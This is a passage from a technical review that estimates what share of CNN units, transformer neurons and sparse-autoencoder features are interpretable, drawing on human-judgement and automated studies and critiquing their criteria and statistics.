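### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the cutoff "surprisingly low" and objects that the researchers give no reason for it. He adds that even the best units they display reach an IoU of only about 30%. As the lamp example shows, a unit can pass even when most of its region is unrelated to its label, so calling it a "detector" is an overstatement.

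However, low scores are partly a result of the method. A unit's region covers about 0.5% of all positions. If "sky" covers 10% of the pixels, a unit that fires only on sky can score at most 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. For a concept that covers 20%, the maximum is 0.025, so no unit could pass the cutoff, however well it matched. These limits are approximate because the program leaves out some images and interpolates the maps. A region of this size placed at random would score at most about 0.005 on average for any concept. The cutoff is at least eight times that, although taking the best of 1,197 concepts makes chance matches more likely.

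A useful detector can also have an IoU well below 1. The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used as their reference in 2020 was trained specifically to label pixels, yet its mean IoU on objects is only 23.4%. One VGG-16 unit in that study matches "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. On a separate collection of photographs, a simple threshold on this unit distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which weights the two groups equally. That result covers one chosen unit, and *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs trained* (2020) reports poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates for units that others had called object detectors.

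Bau and colleagues defended their cutoff in 2017 by saying that other cutoffs change the number of detectors in every network but leave the order of the networks stable. This is a reasonable defence for comparing networks, but not for estimating a base rate, because the share of units that pass changes with the cutoff. The change could be large. Of the first 19 units listed on the page for late-stage conv5, only six have an IoU of 0.10 or more. The list is grouped by label and begins with objects, so these 19 aren't a random sample of the 99 units that pass, but they suggest that a cutoff of 0.10 would remove many of the 99.

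The labels also depend on the activation threshold. When Zhou and colleagues used less than the top 0.5% of activations, the method identified fewer objects, and when they used more, it gave units general labels such as colours. One unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the original threshold, but both matched "brown" at a looser one. The published labels therefore describe only a unit's strongest activations.

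### Units outside the vocabulary

A unit can only match a concept that is in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of something a unit might detect that isn't in the dataset. Broden's concepts can also be too broad. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would cover a small part of the pixels labelled "chair", so it might fail to match even though its meaning is precise. These problems seem to be worst in early layers, where human raters accepted only 37% of the program's labels for units they considered interpretable, compared with 71% in conv5.

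The method also undercounts because it tests one unit at a time, so it misses concepts that several units represent jointly, and because a map misaligned by a few pixels loses some overlap. These errors make the pass rate an underestimate of the share of units with some coherent meaning, while the low cutoff and the disregard for second meanings push it towards an overestimate. The program's output alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

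A newer program, *CLIP dissect*, lets users supply their own list of concepts as a text file. It compares a unit's activations across a set of images with scores from CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a text fits an image, so it doesn't need labelled pixels. Its concept sources include lists of thousands of common English words, and a user who suspects that a unit detects the corners of rooms can add that phrase.

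A longer list of words removes one reason for units to fail to match, but a researcher still has to choose a pass mark to get a base rate, because every unit has some best-matching word, however poor the match. Chance matches are also more likely with 20,000 candidates than with 1,197. Any share measured this way would need its own baseline, perhaps from a rotated layer, before it could replace the 39% for AlexNet's conv5.

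### How few units pass

Freiesleben also argues that only a small fraction of units pass even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors. He doesn't give the share of units that pass, but he estimates that about a quarter of Broden's 1,197 concepts match at least one unit. That is about 300 concepts, and ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, so at least about 15% of them must pass. The actual share could be well above that, because many units can match the same concept. He notes that as many as 37 ResNet units match "airplane". "Small fraction" may be too strong, but the available counts support his broader point that single units with a clear match are a minority.

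He further objects that matching a concept doesn't show that the network uses the unit for it. In 2020, Bau and colleagues addressed this by setting units to zero. Removing the four VGG-16 units that mattered most for "ski resort", which match snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the 20 most important units for each class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%. The researchers chose these units by their effect rather than their labels, so the experiment doesn't show that all labelled units matter. However, units important to more classes tended to match concepts better.

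### The units on display

The project website of Bau and colleagues shows 30 "selected units", ten each from ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, all trained to classify places. The units cover just five concepts: houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes. All 30 pass the cutoff, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293 and a median of about 0.14. A similar figure in the 2017 paper shows each network's two best-scoring units for each concept it illustrates, so these examples come from the top of the range.

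After the early stages of training, between 26% and 40% of units pass in each AlexNet layer trained on labelled photographs, so at least 60% have no label that meets even the low cutoff. Units that pass often have weaker matches than the displayed ones. Of the 30 displayed units, 22 score at least 0.10, compared with six of the first 19 on the conv5 page, though the comparison is inexact because the networks differ. For the displayed VGG-16 and ResNet-152, the published concept counts show only that at least about 18% and 15% of units in the last convolutional layer pass, under somewhat different versions of the test.

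## Vision units judged by people

Human judges aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts, so they can recognise units that Network Dissection's automatic labels miss. Three studies asked people about the units of AlexNet or a close copy of it. In the last convolutional layer, the share of units that passed ranges from 4% to 76%.

### Naming a theme

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compares two networks with the same AlexNet-type design. One had learned to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories of object, and the other had learned to classify photographs of places into 205 kinds. For each unit, the researchers took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and showed judges only the region that drove the response. This makes judging easier, because a photograph of a bedroom contains a bed, a lamp and a wall, while the cut-out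 may contain only the lamp. The researchers measured the region's size by covering small patches of an image at about 5,000 positions and recording how much the activation changed each time.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk named the theme of the 60 cut-outs in their own words and marked the ones that didn't fit. They also assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. To catch careless workers, the researchers added three images with strongly negative activations, and workers could submit an answer only after marking all three as misfits. A unit's precision is the percentage of the 60 cut-outs that fit its theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

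This criterion is fairly easy to meet. The worker chooses the theme after seeing the images, and "blue" or "vertical lines" is acceptable. Up to 14 of the 60 images can be unrelated to the theme, so a polysemantic unit can pass if one of its meanings accounts for most of its strongest activations.

### Checking someone else's phrase

Bau and colleagues later used labels that people had written for the 2014 study to check their own program. For each unit of an AlexNet trained on places, they showed raters 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and asked whether a given phrase described most of those regions. A unit counted as interpretable if the raters agreed with its human-written label. A second group of raters then judged the accepted labels. The last column below is the product of the two results, which estimates the share of all units whose label satisfied both groups.

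| Layer | Units accepted by the first raters | Share | Accepted again by the second group | Share accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 82% | 49% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 76% | 37% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 83% | 53% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 82% | 55% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 91% | 69% |

The first raters accepted 882 of 1,376 units across the whole network, or 64%, which is close to the 2014 figure. Both studies rely on the same set of human labels, which makes their agreement less impressive.

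Accepting a phrase is also easier than writing one. "Most" of 15 images could mean eight, and a rater who sees the word "lamp" will look for lamps. A good control would be to count how often raters accept phrases written for other units, but the published counts include no such correction. On the other hand, a unit with a clear meaning could fail because the original worker described it badly.

The raters seem to have been more lenient than the program. They accepted its labels for 71% of the 194 interpretable conv5 units, or about 138 units, whereas only about 100 units in similar layers pass the program's cutoff.

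### Looking for an object in generated images

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*) found a far lower figure for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they showed people a ten-by-ten grid of synthetic images instead of photographs. An image-generating network produced each image, and an optimiser adjusted the network's input over 200 steps so that the image activated the unit strongly but still looked fairly realistic.

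The study covered all 256 units of conv5 and a random half of the 4,096 units in fc6, the fully connected layer after it. It also covered 995 of the 1,000 output units, each of which stands for one ImageNet category. Five or six people looked at each grid and decided whether its images shared an object, animal or place. Their training included grids whose images shared only a colour, shape or texture, for which the correct answer was no.

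A unit passed if at least 80% of its judges said yes. By this rule, 11 conv5 units (4.3%) passed, as did 3.1% of fc6 units and 59.3% of output units. When a hidden unit passed, its judges usually named the same kind of object. But that object matched the category of the unit's most activating photograph only 34% of the time in conv5 and 23% in fc6, compared with 95% for output units.

Training pushes each output unit to respond to one nameable category, yet about 41% failed the test, so the test misses many units that have a definite meaning. If it misses object units in the hidden layers at the same rate, and never passes a unit by mistake, the true share is about 7% in conv5 (4.3 / 0.593) and about 5% in fc6, both still far below 76%.

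### Why 76% and 4% can both be right

Part of the gap comes from how the studies combined their judges' answers. In Gale and colleagues' experiment, individual judges said yes to 21.7% of the conv5 grids, so with one judge per unit, about 22% of the layer would have passed, five times the published figure. The 2014 labels appear to come from single workers, so disagreement between judges could not make a unit fail.

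Counting only concrete objects excludes another large group of units. Zhou and colleagues report that 115 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of their places network did not detect objects. The remaining 141 (55%) include 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, though it isn't clear whether all 141 reached the 75% mark. The 115 units could still have a theme such as a texture, which would count by the 2014 standard but not the 2020 one.

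Training data also matters, mainly because it changes what units respond to. Zhou and colleagues give a figure of roughly 60% for the layers of both networks, so the overall share of units with some theme doesn't seem to depend much on whether a network learned places or objects. But they found more units for whole objects in the places network, and more for parts of objects in the ImageNet network. Gale and colleagues tested an ImageNet network, and people asked about common objects might well answer "no" for a unit that responds to dogs' legs or noses.

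The type of image people are shown probably matters too. Photographs nearly always contain something with a name, so a unit that responds to fur can look like an animal detector. Generated images are harder for people to read, so they can make a fairly clear unit look less clear than it is.

None of the three studies varied these choices one at a time, so their results can't show how much of the gap each choice explains. The higher figures are reasonable evidence that most units in these layers have a recognisable theme among the photographs that activate them most strongly. They don't show that most units detect objects, and Gale and colleagues' result is good evidence that most don't.

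### The butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues also tested units on 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. One unit in fc6 has a precision of 0.98 for Monarch butterflies, well above the 2014 pass mark, because 59 of its 60 most activating photographs show them. The unit looks like an excellent detector by this measure, but those 59 are only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the collection.

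A perfect detector would hardly do better than that 5%, since only 60 photographs can be in the top 60. The rest of the unit's range is more informative. Monarchs appear at every level of activation, and 72 of them (5.8%) don't activate the unit at all. Of the photographs above the threshold that best separates Monarchs from other images, more than 99% show something else.

The 99% also needs context because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. If a unit fired on every Monarch and on 10% of the other images, 98% of the images it fired on would not be Monarchs. The butterfly unit carries a lot of information about Monarchs, but it isn't enough on its own to find them.

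Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a "terminological point". One standard they consider reasonable requires a unit to have more hits than misses, and more hits than false alarms, at some threshold. They say a lower standard might be defensible, but think the term implies more selectivity than they found. By one strict measure, only 8% of Monarch images activated their best hidden unit (another Monarch unit, in the layer after fc6) more than every non-Monarch image did.

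The choice of measure can change the share of selective units enormously. In fc7, the layer with that second Monarch unit, the researchers analysed 2,239 randomly selected units. Only 14 of them, or 0.6%, had a precision above 0.9 for one ImageNet category. But 1,487, or 66%, scored above 0.9 on a measure that compares average activations:

(average for one category − average for all other images) / (average for one category + average for all other images).

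A score of 0.9 means the category's average is 19 times the average for everything else. The score can overstate how selective a unit is, because many units are inactive on most images and a few strong responses can produce a high score. Gale and colleagues point out that a unit that fires on only one image would score a perfect 1. They also found that many units score nearly as high for a second, unrelated category. One unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

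The same ambiguity affects units that Network Dissection labels "bus". For seven such units in a VGG-16 trained on places, between 8% and 53% of the 100 most activating photographs showed buses. These rates are far above the 0.3% of test photographs that showed buses, but for most of these units, most of the top photographs showed something else.

### Choosing between two images

Forced-choice experiments ask people to choose between options instead of naming anything. Borowski and colleagues showed participants nine reference images that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel and nine that activated it very weakly, and asked which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel. Guessing gives the right answer 50% of the time.

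The main experiment used 45 channels. The researchers drew 36 at random, one from each of four parallel branches in nine blocks of the network, and picked the other nine by hand. Accuracy was 82% with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people judged 80 randomly drawn channels, and accuracy with the same number of reference images was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Accuracy fell to 73% when the only reference was one strongly activating photograph, so people rely on several examples to compare.

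Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task in 2023 to compare nine networks. They tested 767 randomly drawn units, with about 30 online workers for each. With photographs, workers were around 80% accurate for all nine networks, and slightly less accurate for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't make the units easier on average either.

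### Why accuracy isn't a share

An average accuracy of 80% is compatible with different shares of interpretable units. Suppose that people judge 100 units. If 60 are perfectly clear and 40 are meaningless, people would get all of the first group right and, by guessing, half of the second, for a total of 60 + 20 = 80. They would also average 80% if all 100 units were somewhat clear and they were right 80% of the time on each.

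With a pass mark of 90% accuracy, the share of interpretable units would be 60% in the first case and zero in the second. With a pass mark of 75%, the shares would be 60% and 100%. Both cases have the same average, so calculating a base rate requires each unit's accuracy and a pass mark.

Zimmermann and colleagues published their individual results, so such a calculation is possible, but it would be noisy. With 30 answers per unit, a meaningless unit would get at least 20 correct answers by chance about one time in 20. A unit on which people are right 80% of the time in the long run could easily score between 67% and 93%.

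Participants can also score highly without understanding the unit. If a polysemantic unit responds to cats and cars, its reference images show both, so choosing correctly is easy when one of the two new photographs shows a car. Participants can also use the weakly activating images to work out which photograph to reject, and several said these images were important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues say they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and don't know how people did it.

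### Making the task harder

The two new photographs in the standard task come from opposite extremes of a unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their 2023 experiment on two networks with less extreme photographs, starting around the 99th percentile of activation, and kept the reference images the same. Accuracy fell sharply even with this small change, and with synthetic references people did little better than chance. Accuracy fell further as the photographs became less extreme. The units that were easiest in the original task weren't reliably the ones people could still judge well.

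A unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and something else at lower ones, so the reference images might not show what it does at lower levels. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme values. This makes such a split less likely but doesn't rule it out, because several meanings can blend into one smooth distribution. Either way, people who had seen a unit's top images couldn't predict much about its ordinary behaviour.

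Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could predict how changing an image affects a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. The patch was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more strongly. The experiment covered 18 units of InceptionV1, drawn from two branches in each of nine layers, with 50 online workers for each type of reference image.

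Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic references, and between 66% and 67% with the other kinds, including photographs. But people who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. They could beat chance because networks tend to respond to the main object in a picture. Choosing the copy in which that object was more visible gave 63%. The realistic baseline is therefore 60% rather than 50%, and the references added only about seven points. If each unit were either perfectly clear or no help at all, this gain would correspond to (67 − 60) / (100 − 60), or about 18% of units being clear.

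That estimate is very rough because it comes from 18 units and an all-or-nothing assumption. The individual results do look uneven, though, with high accuracy for a few units and accuracy close to chance or just above it for most. The two first authors, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online workers, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) closely followed this design with 191 participants, but used it to compare image-generation methods rather than to find out how many units are clear.

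### Hand-picked and random units

The small advantage that Borowski and colleagues found for hand-picked channels was significant when they analysed both kinds of image together (p = 0.035), but not for either kind alone. They still conclude that any effect of hand-picking is small. All nine hand-picked channels also came from one type of branch, while the random ones came from all four, so a difference between branches could have created part of the gap or hidden a larger one.

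A later experiment shows that selection can matter a great deal. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the people in the forced-choice task with a program. The program uses DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and that its developers tuned to match human judgements. For each of the two new photographs, it subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating references from the average similarity to the strongly activating ones. If the results are Δ₊ for the correct photograph and Δ₋ for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

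p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how confident the program is. When the photographs look equally good, p is 50%. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on the units people had already judged. The researchers estimate that the noise in 30 human answers per unit would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. They then scored untested units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and chose the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring. The program predicted about 99% accuracy for the highest-scoring units and about 60% for the lowest. When 236 people did the task, their accuracy was close to these predictions, and their accuracy on randomly drawn units fell in between.

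The gap is probably larger than the one Borowski and colleagues found because the program ranked every untested unit in each network by a score designed to predict results on this task, and the experiment used only the two ends of the ranking. Showcase examples can therefore be much clearer than average or only slightly clearer, depending on how thoroughly someone searched and what they were looking for.

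The researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. The program allowed them to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores were intermediate, and networks that classify images more accurately tended to have lower averages. These averages aren't base rates, for the same reason that human accuracy isn't one, but the individual scores could be used to calculate the share of units that meet any given pass mark. That would be the share of units that people can match to extreme photographs, which is easier than naming what a unit responds to. The researchers excluded units whose activation never changes.

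## Language-model neurons judged by people

A transformer's neurons are in its feed-forward (MLP) layers. At each token, each of these layers computes the values of its neurons, often several thousand, from its input, applies a nonlinear function to them, and combines the results into an output. The studies in which people judge random samples of these neurons are small, and the share judged interpretable ranges from 28% to 100%, mostly because the studies use different criteria.

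### The SoLU experiment

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a change in a network's design would make its neurons easier to interpret. They replaced the usual activation function with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax gives each neuron a fraction, and the fractions add up to 1. The largest activations get nearly all of it, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A property with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. The researchers hoped this would push the network to give properties their own neurons.

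Models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales the layer's activations, restored the lost performance.

The researchers trained ordinary and SoLU models at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and drew 60 random neurons from each of the ten models. Three of the paper's authors judged the neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from. They spent one to two minutes reading each neuron's top snippets and passed the neuron if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

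| Models | Neurons judged | Share that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 40 layers (four models) | 240 | about 35% | 29–41% |
| SoLU, 1 to 40 layers (four models) | 240 | about 60% | 54–66% |
| Ordinary, 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 23–46% |
| SoLU, 64 layers | 60 | 42% | 30–54% |

The intervals use the Wilson formula and treat the rounded shares as exact. In the smaller models, the gap of 25 percentage points is far too large to be chance. At 64 layers, the gap is 25 neurons against 20, and two models with the same true share would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether SoLU helped in the largest model.

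Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a judge can't work out in two minutes. The ordinary models are weak evidence against this, because their share of interpretable neurons was about the same at 64 layers as at smaller sizes. The researchers also consider whether something about training deep models reduces SoLU's benefit.

They also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, and the share that passed was about halfway between the shares for the other two models. They take this as a sign that the LayerNorm provides some of the benefit by itself. But if 28 of the 60 passed, the 95% confidence interval would run from 35% to 59%, so the LayerNorm might account for almost none or almost all of the benefit.

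### The stricter judge

One of the three judges passed about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. All three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons. When the judges discussed this after the experiment, they concluded that the first judge had applied a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore weak activations in the snippets.

The three judges were colleagues on one paper and had the same instructions, kind of evidence and time limit. The share of ordinary neurons they found interpretable still differed by a factor of two, a much wider range than the 29% to 41% expected from sampling error. For ordinary language models, "between 20% and 40%, depending on the judge" is probably a better summary of this experiment than 35%.

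A judge's strictness may have mattered less for the SoLU neurons because SoLU shrinks weak activations, leaving fewer stray firings for a strict judge to object to. If so, part of SoLU's advantage comes from what the snippets display.

### Weak activations after LayerNorm

The judges saw activations from before the extra LayerNorm. If every activation in a layer is small, LayerNorm scales them all up, so firings that looked negligible in the snippets can still affect the rest of the network.

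One of the researchers studied a neuron that seems to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples from across the neuron's range by whether they fitted that description, using activations from both before and after the LayerNorm. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the description after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron, but Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was striking enough to be real. They suspect that SoLU models carry many properties in small activations spread over many neurons, so someone who looked only at the strong activations could wrongly believe that they understood the whole layer.

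The researchers' later caveat about top examples applies especially "once one begins trying to optimize for large activations to be monosemantic" (to have a single meaning). SoLU does something close to that, while nobody had designed the ordinary models to have clean strong activations, so the caveat weakens the 60% figure more than the 35% figure. Both figures describe only how neurons behave when they fire strongly.

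### The base64 neuron

The same paper presents several very clear neurons as "a few selected examples". One neuron in the one-layer SoLU model appears to fire precisely on base64 text. Three others respond to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Another responds to numbers only when they count people.

All of these come from SoLU models. The researchers say they had mostly failed to find such neurons in ordinary models and, despite significant effort, had made almost no progress on those models' early layers. About four in ten randomly drawn neurons fail a two-minute test even in SoLU models of up to 40 layers, and about two in three fail it in ordinary models.

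The evidence for the base64 neuron is also better than the evidence for a random neuron that passed, because the judges of the random neurons had only the snippets. In a one-layer model, a neuron directly affects the prediction of the next token, so its weights show which tokens it makes more likely. The base64 neuron favours fragments of random-looking, mixed-case strings over common English words, as a base64 neuron should.

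### At least one pattern

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) report a much higher share in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They call a neuron's input weights its "key" and its output weights its "value". The neuron's activation is the dot product of its key and the layer's input, with negative results replaced by zero. This activation sets how much of the value the layer adds to its output, so interpreting a key amounts to interpreting a neuron.

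Their model has 16 layers of 4,096 neurons and was trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total. The layers are the same size, so every neuron had an equal chance of selection. For each one, they searched the training text for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and described each one.

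The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons. The same calculation as for six clear units out of six gives 95% confidence that they would find one for more than 98% of the model's neurons.

Geva and colleagues' criterion requires a pattern to cover three of 25 examples, or 12%, whereas Elhage and colleagues required one rule to cover 80%. Suppose that a neuron's top 25 examples contain five about cricket, five about warships, five that end in "of the", five that end in a date, and five with nothing in common. This neuron has four patterns under Geva and colleagues' criterion but fails the 80% rule, because no pattern covers more than 20% of the examples.

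Many of the 160 neurons may be a bit like this. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which together covered between 65% and 80% of the examples. All of a typical neuron's patterns combined cover no more than the 80% that Elhage and colleagues required of a single rule. Some patterns overlap or are closely related, such as "military" and "ends with 'base'", so 3.6 is not a count of unrelated meanings. Still, every neuron having some pattern is compatible with only a third having one dominant pattern.

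Geva and colleagues argue that a pattern in three examples would be unlikely if the sentences were random. How unlikely depends on the pattern. If 10% of Wikipedia sentences were about sport (an invented figure), a random sample of 25 would include at least three about sport 46% of the time. A pattern like "ends with 'substitutes'" is far less likely to appear by chance.

Most of the patterns in layers 1 to 9 are shallow, such as a shared last word, while more of those in layers 10 to 16 are topics, such as television shows. The researchers supported this division with an automatic test on 1,600 random neurons. Deleting the last token of an example changed the activation more than deleting the first, and this effect was weaker in the upper layers.

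As in the SoLU experiment, the evidence covers only a neuron's strongest activations. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so an average neuron would fire at ten million or more positions in the training text, of which the students saw 25.

### The "press" neuron

Geva and colleagues print all 25 examples for one neuron in layer 5. Of these, 21 end with the word "press" and four are about the press or news, with three fitting both patterns. The first pattern covers 84% of the examples, enough to pass even the 80% rule. This neuron has two patterns, fewer than the sample average of 3.6, and together they cover 88% of its examples.

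A separate table gives patterns for five neurons, with three matching examples for each. Three is the minimum for a pattern, so the table doesn't show whether a pattern covered only three of the neuron's top 25 examples or all of them.

The paper also compares what activates a neuron with what the neuron predicts, and here the chosen examples are much less typical. The researchers converted each neuron's value into a prediction of the next word and checked whether it matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest example. The match rate was close to zero in the lower layers and reached only 3.5% in the upper ones, though that is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The paper illustrates the matches with six neurons, including three whose predictions are correct in 68%, 84% and 92% of their top 50 examples. The six come from the 100 neurons with the most confident predictions,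 and more than half of those 100 had no correct prediction in their top 50 examples.

### Searching for a French neuron

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started with concepts and looked for neurons that matched them. They collected labelled text for over 100 properties, including a passage's language, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation, and trained simple classifiers to detect each property from a limited number of neurons. When the limit is one, the search returns the neuron that best predicts the property. They ran the search on seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

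The search found neurons that are active almost only in French text, in the programming language Go, or in US patent documents. The Go neuron fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting a French neuron to zero increased the smallest model's prediction error on French text by 8% and barely changed its error on other text. In the largest model, the increase on French text was 0.2%.

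This is good evidence that such neurons exist, but it doesn't give a base rate. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so if each of 100 properties had its own perfectly matching neuron, those neurons would make up 0.8% of the smallest model and 0.02% of the largest. Gurnee and colleagues believe their examples represent broader families of neurons found in all language models. That may be true, but a search for chosen properties can't show how much of a model these families make up.

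They also found neurons that seemed to have one clear meaning but didn't. They looked for neurons that respond to compound terms such as "social security" but not to other phrases containing just one of the two words, and many neurons passed this test almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven", among many other things. Yet in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Because that is exactly 80%, a judge using Elhage and colleagues' rule could have accepted it as a neuron for that fragment. This is the kind of mistake described in their caveat, though one case can't show how often it happens.

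Even for the French neuron, the researchers say a single meaning is "extremely difficult to prove". The neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, and it might respond to something too rare to appear in any random sample of text.

Gurnee and colleagues estimate from the models' weights that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. The share of interpretable neurons may therefore depend a lot on the layer. The SoLU experiment can't test this because it sampled only 60 neurons from a 64-layer model, fewer than one per layer.

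### Neurons in a newer model

Few people have judged random neurons in models released since 2024, and only one study appears to report what share were interpretable. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) drew 50 neurons at random from the 9,216 in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For each neuron, one author looked at the ten texts that activated it most strongly in a 200-million-token collection. The neurons were mixed with features from other methods, including sparse autoencoders, and the author didn't know which were which.

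The judge found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 neurons. Six responded to surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark, and eight to broader concepts, such as a topic or sentiment. The interpretable share is therefore 28% (interval 17% to 42%), or 16% if only concepts count. This is compatible with the 35% for Elhage and colleagues' ordinary models, though the judge saw half as many texts and used a different criterion. The sample covers only one layer, and relying on one judge is a serious weakness because the three judges in the SoLU experiment disagreed so much.

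Ye and colleagues also show that the share of interpretable neurons can differ greatly between samples even when nobody picks the neurons for their clarity. They compared the neurons in the same layer with the features of a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. About 6% of the neurons had output weights that closely matched a transcoder feature, and 41% had no similar feature. The researchers judged 50 neurons from each group and found 23 (46%) interpretable in the first and nine (18%) in the second.

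## Sparse-autoencoder features rated by people

People who rate randomly drawn SAE features usually find most of them interpretable. In two studies from 2024, the share ranged from 60% to 97%, depending on the model and layer. For neurons in ordinary language models, Elhage and colleagues found about 35%, and Ye and colleagues found 28%. Features probably are more interpretable than neurons, because people who rated both also rated features higher. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the studies use different models and criteria, and some researchers removed rarely active features before drawing their samples.

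### Features and neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues compared features from their dictionary of 4,096 with neurons in a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored a random set of both without knowing which were which. He had helped write the scoring rubric, which probably made him consistent, but we can't tell from one person's scores how far other people would agree.

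The researchers thought their earlier work had relied too heavily on top activating examples. This time they divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. If a feature's maximum is 11, texts that activate it between 1 and 2 count as much as texts that activate it between 10 and 11. Jermyn interpreted each unit using examples from the whole range and the tokens it makes more likely to come next. He then scored individual intervals against that interpretation, 412 in total from 162 features and neurons, or about 2.5 per unit.

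Jermyn scored each interval out of 14 points. He gave up to 3 for his confidence in the interpretation, up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, up to 3 for how well the promoted next tokens fitted it, and up to 3 for how specific it was. If some promoted tokens didn't fit, he could restore a point when their effects were clearly separate in size from those of the tokens that did.

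The median feature interval scored 12, compared with 0 for the median neuron, which means Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The researchers regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable, though they called this judgement very subjective. Features also scored higher than neurons in automatic scoring by Anthropic's model Claude.

The interpretations fitted weaker activations less well than stronger ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest this may be because a learned feature's direction differs slightly from the correct one. Such a feature would respond correctly when the property is strongly present, but unrelated properties could also activate it weakly.

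### Why a score of 12 isn't a share

The median score for feature intervals was 12, so at least half of them scored 12 or more. If scores above 8 count as a pass, at least half of the intervals pass, and the true share could be as high as 100%. The median score for neurons was 0, so at most half of them can pass at any threshold above zero. This is consistent with the 35% that Elhage and colleagues found, although their judges saw different evidence.

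These limits also apply to intervals rather than whole features. Suppose ten features have three scored intervals each, with scores of 12, 12 and 0. The median interval scores 12, and two thirds of the intervals score above 8. All ten features pass if most of a feature's intervals must score above 8, but none pass if every interval must. Intervals from the same feature also share one interpretation, so 412 scores contain less information than scores for 412 separate features would.

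An interval could also, in principle, reach the mark of 8 with no matching tokens in it, because a confident, specific interpretation that fits the promoted tokens perfectly already earns 9 points. However, a sensible judge would then lose confidence in the interpretation. A score of 12 requires at least 3 of the 5 points for matching tokens, so the high median is better evidence than a high pass rate at 8 would be.

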